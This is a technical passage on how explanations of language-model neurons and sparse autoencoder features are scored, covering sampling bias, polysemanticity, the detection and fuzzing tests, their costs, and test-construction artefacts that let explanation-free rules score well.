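An explanation can also be too narrow, for instance if a unit responds to two unrelated things and the explanation mentions only one. Top-and-random sampling can miss this even though it puts heavy weight on recall, because it mostly measures recall on strong activations, and the thing the explanation leaves out may cause weaker ones.

Imagine a unit that fires at strength 10 on texts about chess, which are 1 in 10,000, and at strength 5 on texts about knitting, which are 9 in 10,000. The 25 top texts are all about chess, so the explainer writes "chess". Over a large random sample, this explanation misses nine out of ten firings. The averages are close to zero for such a rare unit, so the correlation over 10,000 texts is approximately

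r ≈ 10 / √(1 × 10² + 9 × 5²) = 10 / √325 ≈ 0.55

In a top-and-random test, the top texts are again all about chess. The chance that at least one of the 25 random texts is about knitting is 2.2%, as it was for the false alarms on "stop". In the other 98% of tests, the explanation "chess" gets a perfect score.

The missing-labels test represents this situation poorly because it deletes labels at random, so about half of the top texts lose theirs and the score drops. In the chess example, every top text keeps its label, and all of the missing labels belong to texts with weaker activations. The 87.8% that top-and-random sampling achieved on that test is probably too high for units with one dominant meaning.

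An explainer that is given only top-activating texts has the same limitation as the test, so the test is unlikely to show what the explainer missed. Paulo and colleagues recommend ways to write explanations that hold for a broader set of activating contexts.

Researchers knew about the danger of relying on top texts before language models wrote explanations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. As Oikarinen and colleagues summarise it, some neurons looked interpretable when the researchers examined the most strongly activating texts from one dataset, but seemed to do something completely different when they used another. The top texts from each dataset showed a different part of the same neuron's behaviour.

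Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should check an explanation on more than one dataset and look beyond the strongest activations. New top-activating texts from the same dataset are not enough, because they are likely to show the same part of the neuron's behaviour again.

### How many meanings does a neuron have?

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes two responses to polysemantic neurons. Many researchers have switched from neurons to autoencoder features, while others have developed methods that give one unit several descriptions.

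In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) took the second approach. They studied 200 neurons in each of four layers of three language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. For each neuron, they collected strongly activating passages from chatbot conversations and web pages. GPT-4o wrote broad explanations that kept every plausible pattern, then split these explanations into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #". The team used a clustering program to group conditions with similar wording and counted each group as one meaning.

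The neurons averaged between 2.2 and 5.5 meanings, depending on the model and layer. Llama's neurons had the most, averaging at least 4.5 in all four layers. To improve the explanation for each meaning, GPT-4o then proposed eight new versions per round for up to five rounds, and the version with the highest simulation score was selected. This raised the average score in every layer by 0.05 to 0.10, shifting the range of averages from 0.33–0.60 to 0.39–0.66.

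The counts depend heavily on the explainer's wording, because the program clusters descriptions rather than activations. For one Llama neuron, the method produced three explanations: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a notable institution, and town names in general. These look more like one meaning described at three levels of breadth than three unrelated meanings. The sample also favours neurons with many meanings, since Liu and colleagues chose the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often.

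The scores also do not show that several explanations predict a neuron better than one. The only numerical comparison is between the full method and the method without refinement, and both use the same set of meanings. Some of the gain may come from selection, because the method chooses explanations by the kind of score it reports. A direct test would predict a neuron's activations on random text from all its explanations combined, then compare the result with the prediction from a single explanation of similar length.

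### Hidden meanings in autoencoder features

Autoencoder features are supposed to have fewer meanings, but Zhang and Wang found that those with the largest share of the total activation are harder to interpret. They called this share, averaged over all tokens, a feature's dominance. In each autoencoder, they sorted the features by dominance, divided them into quarters, and sampled 20 from each quarter.

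One test uses texts from three activation levels instead of the usual mix of top and random texts. A language model, Mistral-7B, writes an explanation of a feature from its 20 most strongly activating texts. The model is then given one text each from groups with high, medium and low activations, and ranks the three by expected activation using only the explanation. The score is the share of 20 such rankings that are entirely correct. Guessing would score about 17%, since there are six possible orders.

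Across more than 600 autoencoders, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, and the others scored 64.1%. This difference is small but statistically significant (p < 0.000001), and it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders. The gap was 5 to 6 points in TopK and BatchTopK, two designs that directly set how many features may be active, but there was no significant gap in two other designs, Gated and JumpReLU.

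Zhang and Wang matched each dominant feature with another that fired about equally often, because dominant features tend to fire more often and this could have explained the result. The gap was still 2.1 points. In two autoencoders chosen for their large gaps (11.8 and 9.5 points), an ordinary yes-or-no test on the same features showed practically no difference.

A lower score does not prove that a feature has several meanings. The feature might have one meaning that is hard to put into words, or how strongly it fires might depend on something the explanation leaves out. Good predictions do not establish a single meaning either, as Zhang and Wang acknowledge. Their stronger evidence comes from 210 autoencoders trained on artificial data, where they knew every concept and needed no language model as a judge. They measured how reliably one concept was present whenever a feature fired, on a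 scale from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (always). Dominant features again scored lower, between 0.08 and 0.09 compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for the rest, though by this measure no group was close to having one meaning per feature.

If the dominant features have extra meanings that appear in the texts given to the explainer, longer explanations should help those features most. Zhang and Wang tested this on 28 autoencoders by raising the word limit from 15 to 30 and then 60. Scores rose slightly overall, but the gap stayed between 4 and 5 points, possibly because the explainer was always given the 20 strongest texts. More words would not help it name a meaning missing from those texts, just as a longer description of the chess unit would still leave out knitting.

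The ranking test also has limits. It includes only features that fire in at least 80 of the texts examined, which with the usual settings is 5% of about 1,600 short texts, so a feature like the one for "don't stop" would never qualify. And because the feature fires on most of the ranked texts, the test has few chances to catch false alarms, which makes it better at finding what an explanation leaves out than where it is too broad.

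### Why experimenters oversample, and how to correct for it

The best argument for top-and-random sampling is that it reduces variance. Two random samples of 50 texts can give very different scores for the same explanation, or no score at all. A top-and-random sample always contains activations, so its scores vary much less. An experimenter who wants to know whether an explainer can describe strong activations may reasonably accept some bias, because getting equally stable scores from random texts alone would require far more texts.

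The bias would do little harm in comparisons if it raised every score by the same amount. However, it raises scores most for explanations that are too broad, and more for rare units than for common ones. Someone who uses the score to choose between "stop" and "stop after don't" gets a stable answer that is no help. (The order of the texts can also act as a clue to the right answers, which is a separate problem.)

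The standard way to correct a sample that contains too many cases of one kind is to weight each case in proportion to the number of cases it represents. Suppose 100 texts in a collection of a million make the unit fire. If the experimenter tests 25 of those 100 and 25 of the remaining 999,900, each text in the first group represents 4 texts and each text in the second represents about 40,000.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that a proper correction would let top-heavy samples pass the extra-labels test. But for a unit this rare, weights alone are not enough. 98% of samples still contain no false alarm, so their corrected score is still 1. Nearly all the others contain one false alarm, which represents 40,000 texts and lowers the score to about 0.05. Hardly any sample gives a score close to the true one, 0.32.

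The sample needs more of the texts that could reveal a mistake, which in this case are easy to find by searching for "stop". The experimenter can draw the second 25 texts from the 900 that contain the word but do not make the unit fire, so that each represents 36 texts. The weighted total of predicted firings is then 25 × 4 + 25 × 36 = 1,000, of which 100 are correct. Precision is therefore 0.1 and the score is 0.32, with a sample size that is still 50.

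Most explanations are too abstract for a word search, so the experimenter needs a quick way to guess where they apply. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) developed one for image models. People judged whether an explanation fitted a picture, and the researchers tried to estimate the correlation over the whole dataset from as few judgements as possible. Having three raters judge every picture would have cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron.

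Their method is importance sampling, which draws some inputs more often than others and then weights the results to compensate. If h(x) is what input x contributes to the correlation, p(x) is its probability under uniform sampling and q(x) is its probability under the new scheme, then

E_p[h(x)] = E_q[(p(x) / q(x)) × h(x)]

Both sides have the same average, but a good choice of q makes the right-hand side vary much less from sample to sample. The best q draws each input in proportion to the size of its contribution, |h(x)|. That contribution depends on a human label that hasn't been collected yet, so the researchers estimated the labels with SigLIP, an inexpensive model that matches pictures with text. They also gave every picture at least a small chance of being drawn.

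This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to estimate the correlation with the same error. The reduction was similar in simulations with correct labels and in a trial with real raters, which covered five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". Sampling by activation alone, without SigLIP's predictions, also needed fewer labels than uniform sampling, but the reduction was smaller.

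Raters also introduced error by answering wrongly about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem when a concept is rare. If one picture in 1,000 contained a lizard, a single rater would wrongly report lizards in about 130 others. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the raters' answers with a prior guess about how likely the concept was. With a prior of 1%, two "yes" answers out of three mean only a 6% chance that the concept is present, while a majority vote would treat it as certain. Three "yes" answers raise the chance to about 75%.

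Combining ratings this way cut the number needed by a further factor of about 5. Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720, or from about $600 to about $4 per explanation.

These savings may not carry over to sparse features in language models. The sampling rule favours inputs on which the unit is strongly active and the explanation also applies. In the "stop" example, even with perfect guesses about where the explanation applies, over 99% of the draws would be texts with "don't stop" and fewer than 0.1% would be false alarms. A sample of 50 would usually contain no false alarms, so the estimated score would again be close to 1. Neurons in an image model are active to some degree on many pictures, which makes false alarms easier to find. For a very sparse feature, reserving part of the sample for texts that fit the explanation, whatever their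 activation, is safer.

Another way to find false alarms is to have a language model write new texts that fit the explanation and check whether the unit fires on them. This measures precision directly and takes no more work for rare units than for common ones. It should not be the only test, because it favors narrow explanations. For example, "chess" would score perfectly even if the unit also fired on other topics. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend combining precision on generated texts with recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did. The result also depends on how varied the generated texts are. EleutherAI points out that a model given the explanation "stop" might write only sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop", so the test would miss the false alarms.

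## Detection and fuzzing as cheaper tests

A larger test set catches more mistakes, but simulation takes a lot of compute per text because the simulator has to predict the activation at each token. In 2024, researchers at EleutherAI proposed two easier tasks. In detection, the scorer predicts from the explanation whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature.

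### Why a yes-or-no answer might be enough

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation of a sparse feature should work as a classifier that separates texts where the feature fires from texts where it doesn't. The feature's activation is zero almost everywhere, so most of the variation should come from whether it fires at all. A predictor with only two values, zero and the feature's average activation when it fires, could capture most of that variation.

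How much it captures depends on how much the strength of the firings varies. If a feature fires on a share p of tokens, and its activation on those tokens has mean m and standard deviation s, the total variance is

p(1 − p)m² + ps²

The first term comes from whether the feature fires, and the second from differences in how strongly it fires. For a rare feature, 1 − p is close to 1, so a perfect yes-or-no predictor captures about m² / (m² + s²) of the variance. If s is half of m, this is 80%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.89. If s equals m, it is 50%, so the argument is weaker for features with many faint activations and a few very strong ones.

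### The "tight end" example

The prompts for both tests include a worked example with the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The scorer gets five texts at a time, in random order, and returns a list of five ones and zeros. The table shows shortened texts with the prompts' answers. A dash means the text isn't in that prompt.

| Text | Detection | Marked words in fuzzing | Fuzzing |
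|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski | 1 | tight end | 1 |
| tackle Byron Bell and guard Amini | 1 | line, tackle, tackle, guard | 1 |
| LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington | 0 | defensive, to the | 0 |
| Months in *The Lord of the Rings* | 0 | – | – |
| Videos about recent tragedies | 0 | – | – |
| Offensive line coaches are large men | – | about, men | 0 |
| Running backs and a defensive end | – | running backs, end | 1 |

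In detection, the scorer judges the whole text, while in fuzzing the answer is 1 only if the explanation fits every marked token. The text on coaches is about football, but the marked tokens are "about" and "men", so the scorer can't answer correctly from the topic alone.

The answers also show that a short explanation can be interpreted in different ways. The detection prompt marks the text about a defensive end as a non-match but the one about a tackle and a guard as a match, while the fuzzing prompt marks "end" in "defensive end" as correct. Two careful readers could easily disagree about these cases, so some of a scorer's mistakes will come from vague wording in the explanation.

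For a real feature, the experimenter sorts the activating texts by strength, divides them into ten equal groups, and draws some from each. EleutherAI initially used 50 activating texts and 20 random ones for detection. A scorer that always answered yes would be right on 71% of these, so the team graded the answers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of other texts rejected)

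Under balanced accuracy, always answering yes scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 texts of each kind, which makes balanced accuracy equal to ordinary accuracy.

EleutherAI first made the false items for fuzzing by taking activating texts and marking random tokens on which the feature did not fire. The scorer did very badly on these items, and the team suspected that the task was too hard. The *eleuther_fuzz* score on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, instead uses false items made by marking random tokens in texts that don't activate the feature. These are easier, because the scorer can often reject a text as off topic without using the marks. This score therefore partly measures the same thing as detection.

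### Surprisal and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues also proposed two scores that don't ask the scorer a question. Surprisal scoring measures how much more probable a language model finds a text after reading the explanation than after reading the dummy description "Various unrelated sentences":

log p(text | explanation) − log p(text | dummy description)

The explanation "four-digit years" should make a text that mentions 2012 more probable but have little effect on the probability of a recipe. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each text into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are.

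Both methods give each text a value, and the final score is the chance that a random activating text gets a higher value than a random non-activating one. Guessing would again score 0.5. (A fifth method, intervention scoring, tests explanations of a feature's effects on the output.)

### What the tests cost in 2024

The table shows Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each. The scorer is Llama 3.1 70B in every row except embedding, which uses a much smaller model.

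| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | – | about $50 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 |

Detection cost about a sixth as much as all-at-once simulation and a thirtieth as much as token-by-token simulation, the only simulation method that works without access to the probabilities of the prompt's tokens. The true cost gap may be wider, because simulation benefits more than detection from a stronger, more expensive scorer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator, even the all-at-once method cost $31,500.

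However, the estimates ignore caching, which lets a provider charge less for the parts of a prompt that repeat across requests. About 70% of detection's input could come from a cache, compared with 83% for all-at-once simulation. If cached tokens were free, simulation would be billed for only about 3.4 times as much input as detection.

### Agreement with people

To check the scores, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts, 700 in total. The ratings ran from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). The researchers averaged the ratings for each explanation and computed their rank correlation with each score:

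| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With only 81 explanations, the order of the top three is uncertain. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and from 0.44 to 0.72 for simulation. The rating scale may also favour fuzzing, since the top rating depends on the active tokens and fuzzing is the test that marks them. But detection and fuzzing agreed with people about as well as simulation did, so there is little sign that the savings reduced quality.

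A later experiment got closer agreement between people and models by giving both the same task. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed them four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked which was the odd one out. Across 56 features, the rank correlation between human accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 0.85. However, this test evaluates the feature itself, so it can't be used to judge a particular explanation of it.

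*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested the stability of detection and fuzzing scores by scoring the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. It reports the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 means that the change made no difference. Fuzzing was less stable than detection when the researchers reworded the explanations without changing their meaning, with shares of 0.24 and 0.27 on features from two models, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 for detection. Both scores were also unstable when the researchers drew a new random set of activating texts, with shares of 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing.

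Shares can also be low because the features have similar scores to begin with, so low shares don't prove that a test is mostly noise. They are still a good reason not to rank individual features by a single run of either test.

### What each test misses

Paulo and colleagues compared scoring methods on 800 explanations. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection, 0.28 for embedding and 0.15 for surprisal. A sparse feature is zero on nearly every token, so a simulation score depends mainly on whether the simulator identifies the tokens where the feature is active. Fuzzing is closest to simulation because it also tests this, while detection only requires identifying the right texts.

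The team also picked out features on which the scores disagree:

| Explanation, shortened | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs that link a subject to additional information | Fuzzing, 0.90 | Detection, 0.43 |
| URLs containing query parameters | Fuzzing, 0.97 | Simulation, 0.19 |
| Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation, 0.73 | Embedding, 0.43 |
| Words indicating movement or progression | Embedding, 0.74 | Simulation, 0.04 |

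The linking-verb feature fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Fuzzing marks the word, so the scorer can match it to the explanation. Detection leaves the word unmarked, and the explanation is useless there because it fits almost any English text. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score therefore suggests that an explanation names the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature.

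For the URL feature, fuzzing marks the active part of the link, while a simulator has to predict which part is active. The conjunction feature fires on "plus", which the simulator identifies easily, but the embedding model compares whole texts, and a sentence about installation costs doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions. For the movement feature, the embedding model matched the general subject of the texts, but the simulator predicted activation on the wrong words.

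None of these tests reliably catches the mistake of explaining the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" as "the word stop". In fuzzing, that explanation fits every correctly marked token and almost no randomly marked one, so it still scores well. In detection, a sample of 100 non-activating texts would have only about a 9% chance of containing a "stop" that exposes the mistake, and a single false alarm would lower balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.995.

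Even at detection's lower price, random texts are an expensive way to find false alarms. A 95% chance of finding one requires roughly 3,300 texts, which would cost over $19,000 per 100,000 features, about as much as token-by-token simulation on 100 texts.

Texts that activate similar features make better false items. EleutherAI tried this in 2024, using features whose directions in the autoencoder were close to that of the feature being tested. Balanced accuracy dropped from above 80% to about chance. The drop exaggerates how poorly the explanations distinguish similar features, because such features often fire on the same texts and the team had not removed the shared texts.

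*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a related weakness, which is that one explanation can fit many features. In one set of annotations, 101 features shared the explanation "plural nouns", which could score well on detection for each of them without distinguishing between them. The paper proposes discrimination scoring, in which a judge model uses the explanation to compare texts for the feature with texts for other features that fire in similar places. It recommends using this alongside detection and fuzzing, because an explanation might distinguish a feature from its neighbours but still predict its activations badly.

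### Which examples the explainer should see

Because detection and fuzzing take little compute, Paulo and colleagues could test explanations at every level of activation. For each of more than 500 features, they used 10 activating texts from each of the ten strength groups and 100 non-activating texts. The explainer saw 40 examples of each feature, chosen in one of three ways. The table gives median scores.

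| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Explanations written from the strongest activations were more specific. They rejected non-activating texts better, but their accuracy fell faster as the activations got weaker. Explanations written from activations of all strengths covered the weaker ones better but were sometimes too broad.

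One feature fires on "buffer" and on related words, including "buff" and "Buffy". An explanation written from only the strongest activations described just the concept of a buffer and scored 0.74 on detection. An explanation written from activations at all levels also mentioned the colloquial words and the television show, and scored 0.93. A test on only the strongest activations would not have revealed what the narrower explanation left out, as with the unit for chess and knitting.

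For another feature, the strongest examples clearly involved food, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89. The wider sample hid the pattern, and the explainer's vague description of tokens near prepositions and articles scored 0.54.

Overall, wider sampling scores only 0.04 higher on fuzzing and 0.02 higher on detection, and it scores lower on embedding. The test also favours explanations written from examples at all activation levels, because it gives every level equal weight. Someone who cares only about strong activations might reasonably prefer the narrower explanation.

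Whether weak activations deserve equal weight depends partly on whether they carry information. Paulo and Belrose found that the odd-one-out task was harder with weakly activating texts, but accuracy stayed well above chance. In a variant where all five texts activated the feature, Llama 3.1 70B picked out one weak activation among four strong ones 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Weak activations therefore carry information, which can differ from the information in strong ones.

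### Detection and fuzzing in current use

Detection is now part of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for comparing autoencoders. GPT-4o-mini judges 14 texts for each of 1,000 features: 10 random texts, the 2 with the strongest activations, and 2 drawn with probability proportional to their activation. Sampling in proportion to activation also favours strong activations, so the benchmark rarely includes the weak activations on which narrow explanations fail.

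The SAEBench score is plain accuracy. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answers no gets 10 out of 14 right and scores 0.71. For comparison, a typical result is the average of 0.839 that Chanin (2026) got in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by scoring one autoencoder five times. Each feature's score is based on only 14 answers, but the average over many features was steady enough that a difference of 0.016 or more between two single runs counted as reliable.

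Neuronpedia displays fuzzing scores for individual features, where small samples matter more. Its description says the score uses 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. The stored runs for GPT-2 small that Chen examined used only 20 activating and 5 non-activating texts, so one mistake on a non-activating text lowers the score by 0.1. The scorers, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838 on these runs, although the placement of the marks can reveal the answers.

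Other researchers use detection to filter or compare explanations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) analyses the wording of explanations only for features with a detection accuracy above 0.7. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) uses EleutherAI's software but reports the F1 score. These metrics are not interchangeable. On SAEBench's mix of texts, a judge that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 0.71, a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.

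## Rules that score well without reading the explanation

Balanced accuracy gives no credit for a constant answer, but a scorer can still do well by working out the answers from how the experimenter built the test items. Chen measured how well this could work on public test data, using rules that ignore both the explanation and the words of the text. These explanation-free rules may use only a token's position, the marks in a fuzzing item, or which text a token belongs to. On the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, two of these rules score higher on average than the language models that took the tests.

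The idea comes from research on natural language inference, a task in which a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple classifier labelled many hypotheses correctly without seeing the premise, because the crowd workers who wrote them had left patterns in the wording. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports that a stronger model got 70% of labels right from the hypothesis alone, compared with 88% from both sentences.

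### The peak in the middle of the text

Most of the stored tests cover one autoencoder, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Each activating text is a 17-token crop around the feature's strongest activation, which usually puts that activation on the ninth token. In a random sample of 500 features, Chen found the strongest activation on the ninth token in 91.3% of activating texts.

A simulator could therefore predict 1 on the ninth token of every text and 0 everywhere else. The correlation it would get is

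r = (μ_c − μ_o) × √(π(1 − π)) / σ_a

Here μ_c and μ_o are the feature's average activations on the centre tokens and on all other tokens, π is the share of tokens at the centre, and σ_a is the standard deviation of the activations. None of these depends on the explanation.

Suppose a test has 20 activating and 5 non-activating texts, and the feature fires with strength 1 on the ninth token of each activating text and nowhere else. μ_c is 0.8, μ_o is 0, π is 1/17 and σ_a is 0.212, so the rule scores 0.89. Real features also fire on neighbouring tokens and vary in strength, but the rule averaged 0.732 over the 500 features. On 49 features from the same autoencoder, the language model Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.386 when it simulated the activations from the explanations.

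For fuzzing, the corresponding rule is to answer yes if the ninth token is marked. It reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 1,001 stored runs, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than Llama 3.1 70B (0.864 compared with 0.812), but the rule scored higher than Gemini on 312 runs and lower on 59.

The figure of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks, because Neuronpedia stores the texts, the activations and the scorer's answers, but not the marks. Chen had to rebuild them from the code of the scoring software, a modified copy of EleutherAI's, and to infer which version had produced the runs. That code marks every token of an activating text whose activation is at least 30% of the text's maximum. In the false items it marks randomly chosen positions, but it resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks keep landing in the same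 places, which almost never include the ninth token.

Only the positions of the marks in the false items depend on the inferred seed, so Chen also calculated the rule's expected score with those marks placed at random. False items have 3.6 marks on average, so about a fifth would have one on the ninth token, and the rule would wrongly accept them. This lowers its balanced accuracy to 0.880, still above the scorers' average. But the rule beats the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The size of the centre rule's advantage over the language models therefore depends on whether Chen rebuilt the marks correctly.

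### Marks that give away the false items

A second rule for fuzzing uses only the number of marked tokens. Neuronpedia describes the false items as having random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as the activating texts, but the rebuilt code differs slightly. To decide how many tokens to mark in a false item, it counts all the tokens on which the feature fires in each activating text, averages the counts and rounds up. In the activating texts, it doesn't mark tokens below 30% of the maximum.

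Suppose a feature fires on three or four tokens per text, but only one or two are strong. Every false item then gets four marks, while most activating texts get one or two. A scorer could answer "no" whenever it counted four marks. On the GPT-2 runs, false items had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts had 1.9. The counting rule scored 0.969 regardless of the seed.

Changing how the software crops the texts does not remove the problem. Neuronpedia's newer runs, on features from Gemma-2-2B, use 127-token texts in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the centre rule's score drops to 0.552. But the false items average 19.9 marks and the activating texts 9.2, so counting marks works even better than before.

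The current version of EleutherAI's software, delphi, no longer centres the texts by default, but it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a false item, along with at least one other. Only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark on the 25th token. If a user turns centring on, the peak of each activating text also falls on that token, so checking for a mark there stops working, but a mark on the last token still identifies the false items.

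| Fuzzing items | Explanation-free rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Yes if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Yes unless the number of marks is that of the false items | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | The same counting rule | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings | Yes unless the 25th token has a mark | 0.978 | – |
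| delphi, centred | Yes unless the last token has a mark | 0.994 | – |

The Gemma figures come from just 27 runs on 12 features, and Chen chose the rule in the last row after seeing the data. Chen built the delphi items with EleutherAI's code, so there are no stored answers to compare them with. Chen also noticed that delphi uses the same seed to choose examples for the explainer and for the test, so for every feature, 10 of the 50 activating test texts were also among the explainer's examples.

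Detection avoids these cues because its texts have no marks. SAEBench, for instance, also crops its texts around the peak but doesn't mark the peak.

Any rule that uses only the marks has a maximum score, which depends on how differently the experimenter marks true and false items:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each mark pattern's frequency in true items and its frequency in false items. Suppose that true items have one mark in 50% of cases, two in 40% and four in 10%, while false items always have four. The differences are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, so TV is 0.9 and no rule that counts marks can score above 0.95. Answering no to every item with four marks and yes to the rest reaches that limit. If every pattern is equally common in true and false items, TV is zero and all such rules score 0.5.

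### The strongest texts come first

The third cue, which concerns simulation, is the order of the texts. In the files that Bills and colleagues released, each neuron's five top-activating texts come before the random ones. Chen tested a rule that predicts 1 on every token of the first five texts and 0 on all the others. On 400 neurons, this rule averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, and it scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of them.

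GPT-4 was not given the order of the texts, and Chen thought of the rule only after the main analysis, so the result does not show that GPT-4 used the rule. The result is informative because a simulation score is supposed to measure how well an explanation predicts which tokens make the neuron fire, and the rule scores well even though it makes the same prediction for every token in a text.

The correlation can reward such a rule because it combines two kinds of success. Let a_ij be the activation at token i of text j, ā_j the average for that text and ā the average over all texts. Each activation's distance from the overall average then has two parts:

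a_ij − ā = (a_ij − ā_j) + (ā_j − ā)

The first part is how far the token is from its text's average, and the second is how far the text is from the overall average. The predictions s_ij split in the same way. The numerator of the correlation multiplies the two distances at each token and adds up the products, which gives four sums. Two of them combine a within-text part with a between-text part, and both are zero, because the between-text part is constant within a text and the within-text parts add up to zero. This leaves

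Σ(a_ij − ā)(s_ij − s̄) = Σ(a_ij − ā_j)(s_ij − s̄_j) + Σ(ā_j − ā)(s̄_j − s̄)

The sums of squares in the denominator split in the same way. Let η² be the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² the same share for the predictions. Dividing by the denominator gives

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between the within-text parts, and r_b is the correlation between the text averages, weighted by text length. A predictor that is constant within each text has η̂ = 1, so the first term is zero and the score is r_b × η. Its maximum score is η, which it reaches if it predicts the average activation of every text correctly.

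Two texts of five tokens are enough to show the effect.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True activations | 0, 5, 0, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | – |
| Right text, no choice of tokens | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Right positions, no choice of text | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.61 |

The true activations average 2 in the first text, 0 in the second and 1 overall. Their squared distances from the overall average add up to 40, of which 10 comes from the difference between the texts' averages, so η = √(10/40) = 0.5. The first predictor puts the two texts in the right order, so r_b is 1 and its score is 0.5. It has no token-level skill, since it gives the tokens that fire the same value as their neighbours. The second predictor has the same average in both texts, so the between-text part of its score is zero. Its r_w is 0.71, and multiplying by √(1 − 0.25) gives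 a score of 0.61.

On the 400 neurons, η averages 0.288. This is the highest average score a predictor can get if it treats all tokens in a text alike. No usable rule would reach it, because that requires knowing each text's true average activation. GPT-4's score of 0.160 is well below η, so that score alone can't show that GPT-4 identified the right tokens.

The between-text part isn't worthless. A simulator that works out from the explanation which texts activate a unit has used the explanation, and detection tests only for this. But two simulators with the same score may have quite different skills, and how much the between-text part can contribute depends on which texts the experimenter puts in the test. (Chen also used the split to compare simulators on these neurons.)

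### Natural texts cut at random

Chen next tried to build test items without the position cue and see whether a scorer could still do well on them. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) describes Jev as a decision model, which takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. For every token, Chen gave Jev the explanation and ten options, from "nothing to do with the description" to the strongest possible instance of it. The predicted activation was the average of the ten levels, weighted by Jev's probabilities.

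Joining four of Neuronpedia's crops into one longer passage only moved the activation peaks to the centres of the four pieces. A rule that predicted peaks there still scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

Chen then went back to ordinary web text. For each of 49 features, the new test had five 64-token texts containing an activation, cut so that the activation fell at a random position, and five texts chosen without regard to the feature. The first version of this test also failed because the activation peaks clustered near the ends of the texts, and Chen discarded it before scoring anything.

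Chen also had to include a special start token when recomputing activations. GPT-2 small's internal state at the first token is about 29 times the usual size, and the autoencoder was trained with the start token in that position. When Chen left it out, the first real word took its place and received most of the activation. The recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's crops then had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the published ones, compared with 0.98 when the start token was included. Scoring explanations on new texts without the start token therefore largely tests them against an artefact.

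| Predictor on the natural texts | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, with the feature's explanation | 0.331 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with the feature's explanation | 0.194 |
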